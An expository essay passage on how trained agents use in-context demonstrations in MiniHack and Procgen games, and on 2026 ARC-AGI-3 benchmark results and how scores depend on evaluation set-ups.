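In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) changed nearly everything between training and testing except the set of actions. They used MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks based on the game NetHack, and Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. In each collection, they trained on 12 tasks and tested on 4 others. One Procgen training game is about a fish that eats smaller fish, and one test game is about a ninja who jumps between ledges.

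Before each test, the model received between one and seven demonstrations by an expert on the same level it was about to play, so it did not have to discover how to play. The experiment therefore measures how well a frozen model can use a demonstration from an unfamiliar game, but does not test whether it can find the goal on its own.

A model trained on single episodes could not do this. In one comparison, two Transformers trained on 100,000 levels of a MiniHack task with several connected rooms each received a demonstration of a labyrinth. The one trained on sequences of several episodes earned an average return of 0.780, compared with −0.323 for the one trained on single episodes.

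The composition of the training sequences also mattered. Raparthy and colleagues varied what they call trajectory burstiness, the probability that a sequence contains at least two episodes from the same level. Another episode from the same level helps the model predict the expert's next action much more than episodes from different levels do, so training on sequences with repeated levels does more to teach the model to use the other episodes in its context. Performance on new tasks after one demonstration was best when every sequence contained a repeated level. Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer depended on its training data in the same way.

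One of their baselines tests recall directly by finding the current state in the demonstrations and taking the action the expert took there. In a deterministic game, this lookup works perfectly because the agent never leaves the demonstrated path. The researchers therefore made the games unpredictable by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action instead of the one it had chosen, with a probability of 0.2 in Procgen.

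If a route has ten turns and the agent takes each one on time with probability 0.8, it follows the whole route exactly in only about 11% of attempts. Otherwise it overshoots at least once and may end up in a state that is missing from the demonstration, where the lookup can't help. In MiniHack, the Transformer did better than the lookup when given at least one demonstration. It generally did better in Procgen too, although the lookup was competitive in the game Plunder.

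The Transformer must therefore have used something beyond exact matching. It might be enough for the model to find the most similar recorded state and adapt the action slightly. Training in unpredictable environments seems to encourage this looser matching. Models trained on such data did better on new tasks than models trained on deterministic data, even when the new task was deterministic. The researchers suggest that exact copies of an episode in the deterministic data had taught the model only to copy.

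### When more training tasks stopped helping

Raparthy and colleagues also varied the number of MiniHack training tasks. Performance on five unseen tasks improved as that number rose from one to eight, then levelled off. Adding levels of a single task helped up to about 30,000 levels, and larger models helped up to about 30 million parameters. In the regression experiments' terms, adding levels increases the number of tasks, and adding kinds of task increases their spread.

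The plateau at eight tasks is weak evidence about how much variety a model needs in general. The comparison stops at 12 tasks, all from the same dungeon world, so the last four may have added little new. The researchers suspect that the gains depend on how similar the training and test tasks are.

To see how the model succeeded or failed on eight unseen tasks, one study measured how often it chose the demonstrated action in states that also appeared in the demonstration.

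| Unseen MiniHack tasks | Agreement with the demonstration | Return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Memento-F2 | High | High | The model uses the demonstration |
| MazeWalk-15, MazeWalk-45 | Low | High | The weights already contain a way to solve mazes |
| River-Narrow, Memento-F4 | High | Low | One mistake leads to a state with no way back |
| Lava-Crossing, Hide-N-Seek-Big | Low | Low | The task is too unlike the training tasks |

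Calling the two MazeWalk tasks "unseen" can be misleading, because an easier version, MazeWalk-9, was among the training tasks. The model did well on the two harder versions without following the demonstration. This is evidence that it generalised from its weights, but we can infer little from it about learning in context. In River-Narrow, the model learned in context quite well and still failed, so a low return does not mean that the model learned nothing.

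An expert demonstration provides much of the information that a Dark Room agent has to find for itself. Other researchers have trained agents to learn varied tasks from their own rewards. Raparthy and colleagues contrast their 12 tasks with the billions that DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team used to train a model that could learn new tasks by trial and error. OmniRL also needed a huge number of synthetic tasks before it could adapt to random rules. Learning unfamiliar rules from reward therefore seems to require much more varied training than returning to a hidden goal, although no one has compared the two with the same model and data.

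### Games that do not state their goal

Large language models train on far more varied material than any of these agents. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games launched in March 2026, tests whether they can learn a new game without a demonstration, rules or a stated goal. The player has to work out how each game behaves and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

At each step in ARC-AGI-3, a model receives a 64×64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). *OPINE-World* (2026) represents the model's evidence as a history of observations, actions and rewards, the same kind of record that an agent reads in Dark Room.

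The score compares how many actions a model needs for each level with how many people new to the game needed. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. Aimless wandering eventually finds the goal in Dark Room, but it would score very low here because it takes many actions.

Remembering where a reward arrived is also of limited use, because the reward for finishing a level comes when the level is over, and the next one has to be solved afresh. If a level ends when a red block reaches a blue square, the player needs that rule in the next level, but the square's old position may be no help.

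### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Zeng and colleagues report that the best verified score on the semi-private set was 0.51% when the games came out in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 7.78% in July. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists scores of 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.09% on 10 November.

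These scores depend heavily on what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Another set-up, the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) compares the two. At the maximum reasoning level, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with the adapter.

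The foundation published further results on 4 December, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises. The table combines them with the highest scores on ARC Prize's list.

| Model | Date of listing (2026) | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
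| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Two models can be compared fairly only within one column. The figures that circulated in September, 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from different set-ups, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With notes alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

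OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this with the official 7.8%, a nearly fivefold difference. Sol's earlier score of 13.33% on the public games is probably a better comparison, and it fits the tripling in OpenAI's title. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that such settings are legitimate if they are available to every user and nobody designed them for the benchmark.

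### What the models need to remember

The gap between the two set-ups resembles the effect of clearing an agent's summary, in that performance drops when less of the past is available, even though the weights are the same. But the adapter preserves several things, including the model's conclusions about the game, so the gap does not show how much the record of states and rewards contributes by itself.

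According to TNW's article, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none". If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, most of the benefit must come from the history of play or from the model's visible replies. A direct test would keep the full history of observations and actions but delete everything the model had written about them.

Other systems use the history more explicitly. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the foundation's prize for the best paper with a method that stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that record with code. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, has a language model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program against the recorded moves, and use it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% for the same model without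 Schema. Games with a score below 80 got a second run at a higher level of reasoning, and the better result counted. This favors Schema a little but is unlikely to explain a difference of 82 percentage points.

Schema separates recall from computation. It stores past moves as evidence, and its program models the game and can predict the results of moves nobody has tried. ARC Prize observed something similar in GPT-6 Astra without such a system. The model described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its actions. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The rules it wrote are weaker evidence of how it chooses actions than the results of editing its internal activity would be, but it is hard to see how recall of visited states alone could make it so efficient on levels it had never played.

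The frontier models therefore do much more than recall goals. Their success does not show that the small Dark Room models also do more, since those models trained on rooms where goal recall was enough.

It is also unclear how different the games are from what the language models had already learned. Their training includes a lot of text about games, and a developer could have trained on the public ARC-AGI-3 games or on imitations of them. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud while they play, finds that both people and language models guess some of the mechanisms before triggering them, by analogy with familiar things. For example, a player who sees what look like a key and a door can guess what to do with little exploration.

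One proposal is to use games whose rules contradict such expectations, so that a model can discover the rules only by interacting with the game. For example, the key might close the door. The simplest case is the reversed-label test with actions in place of words.
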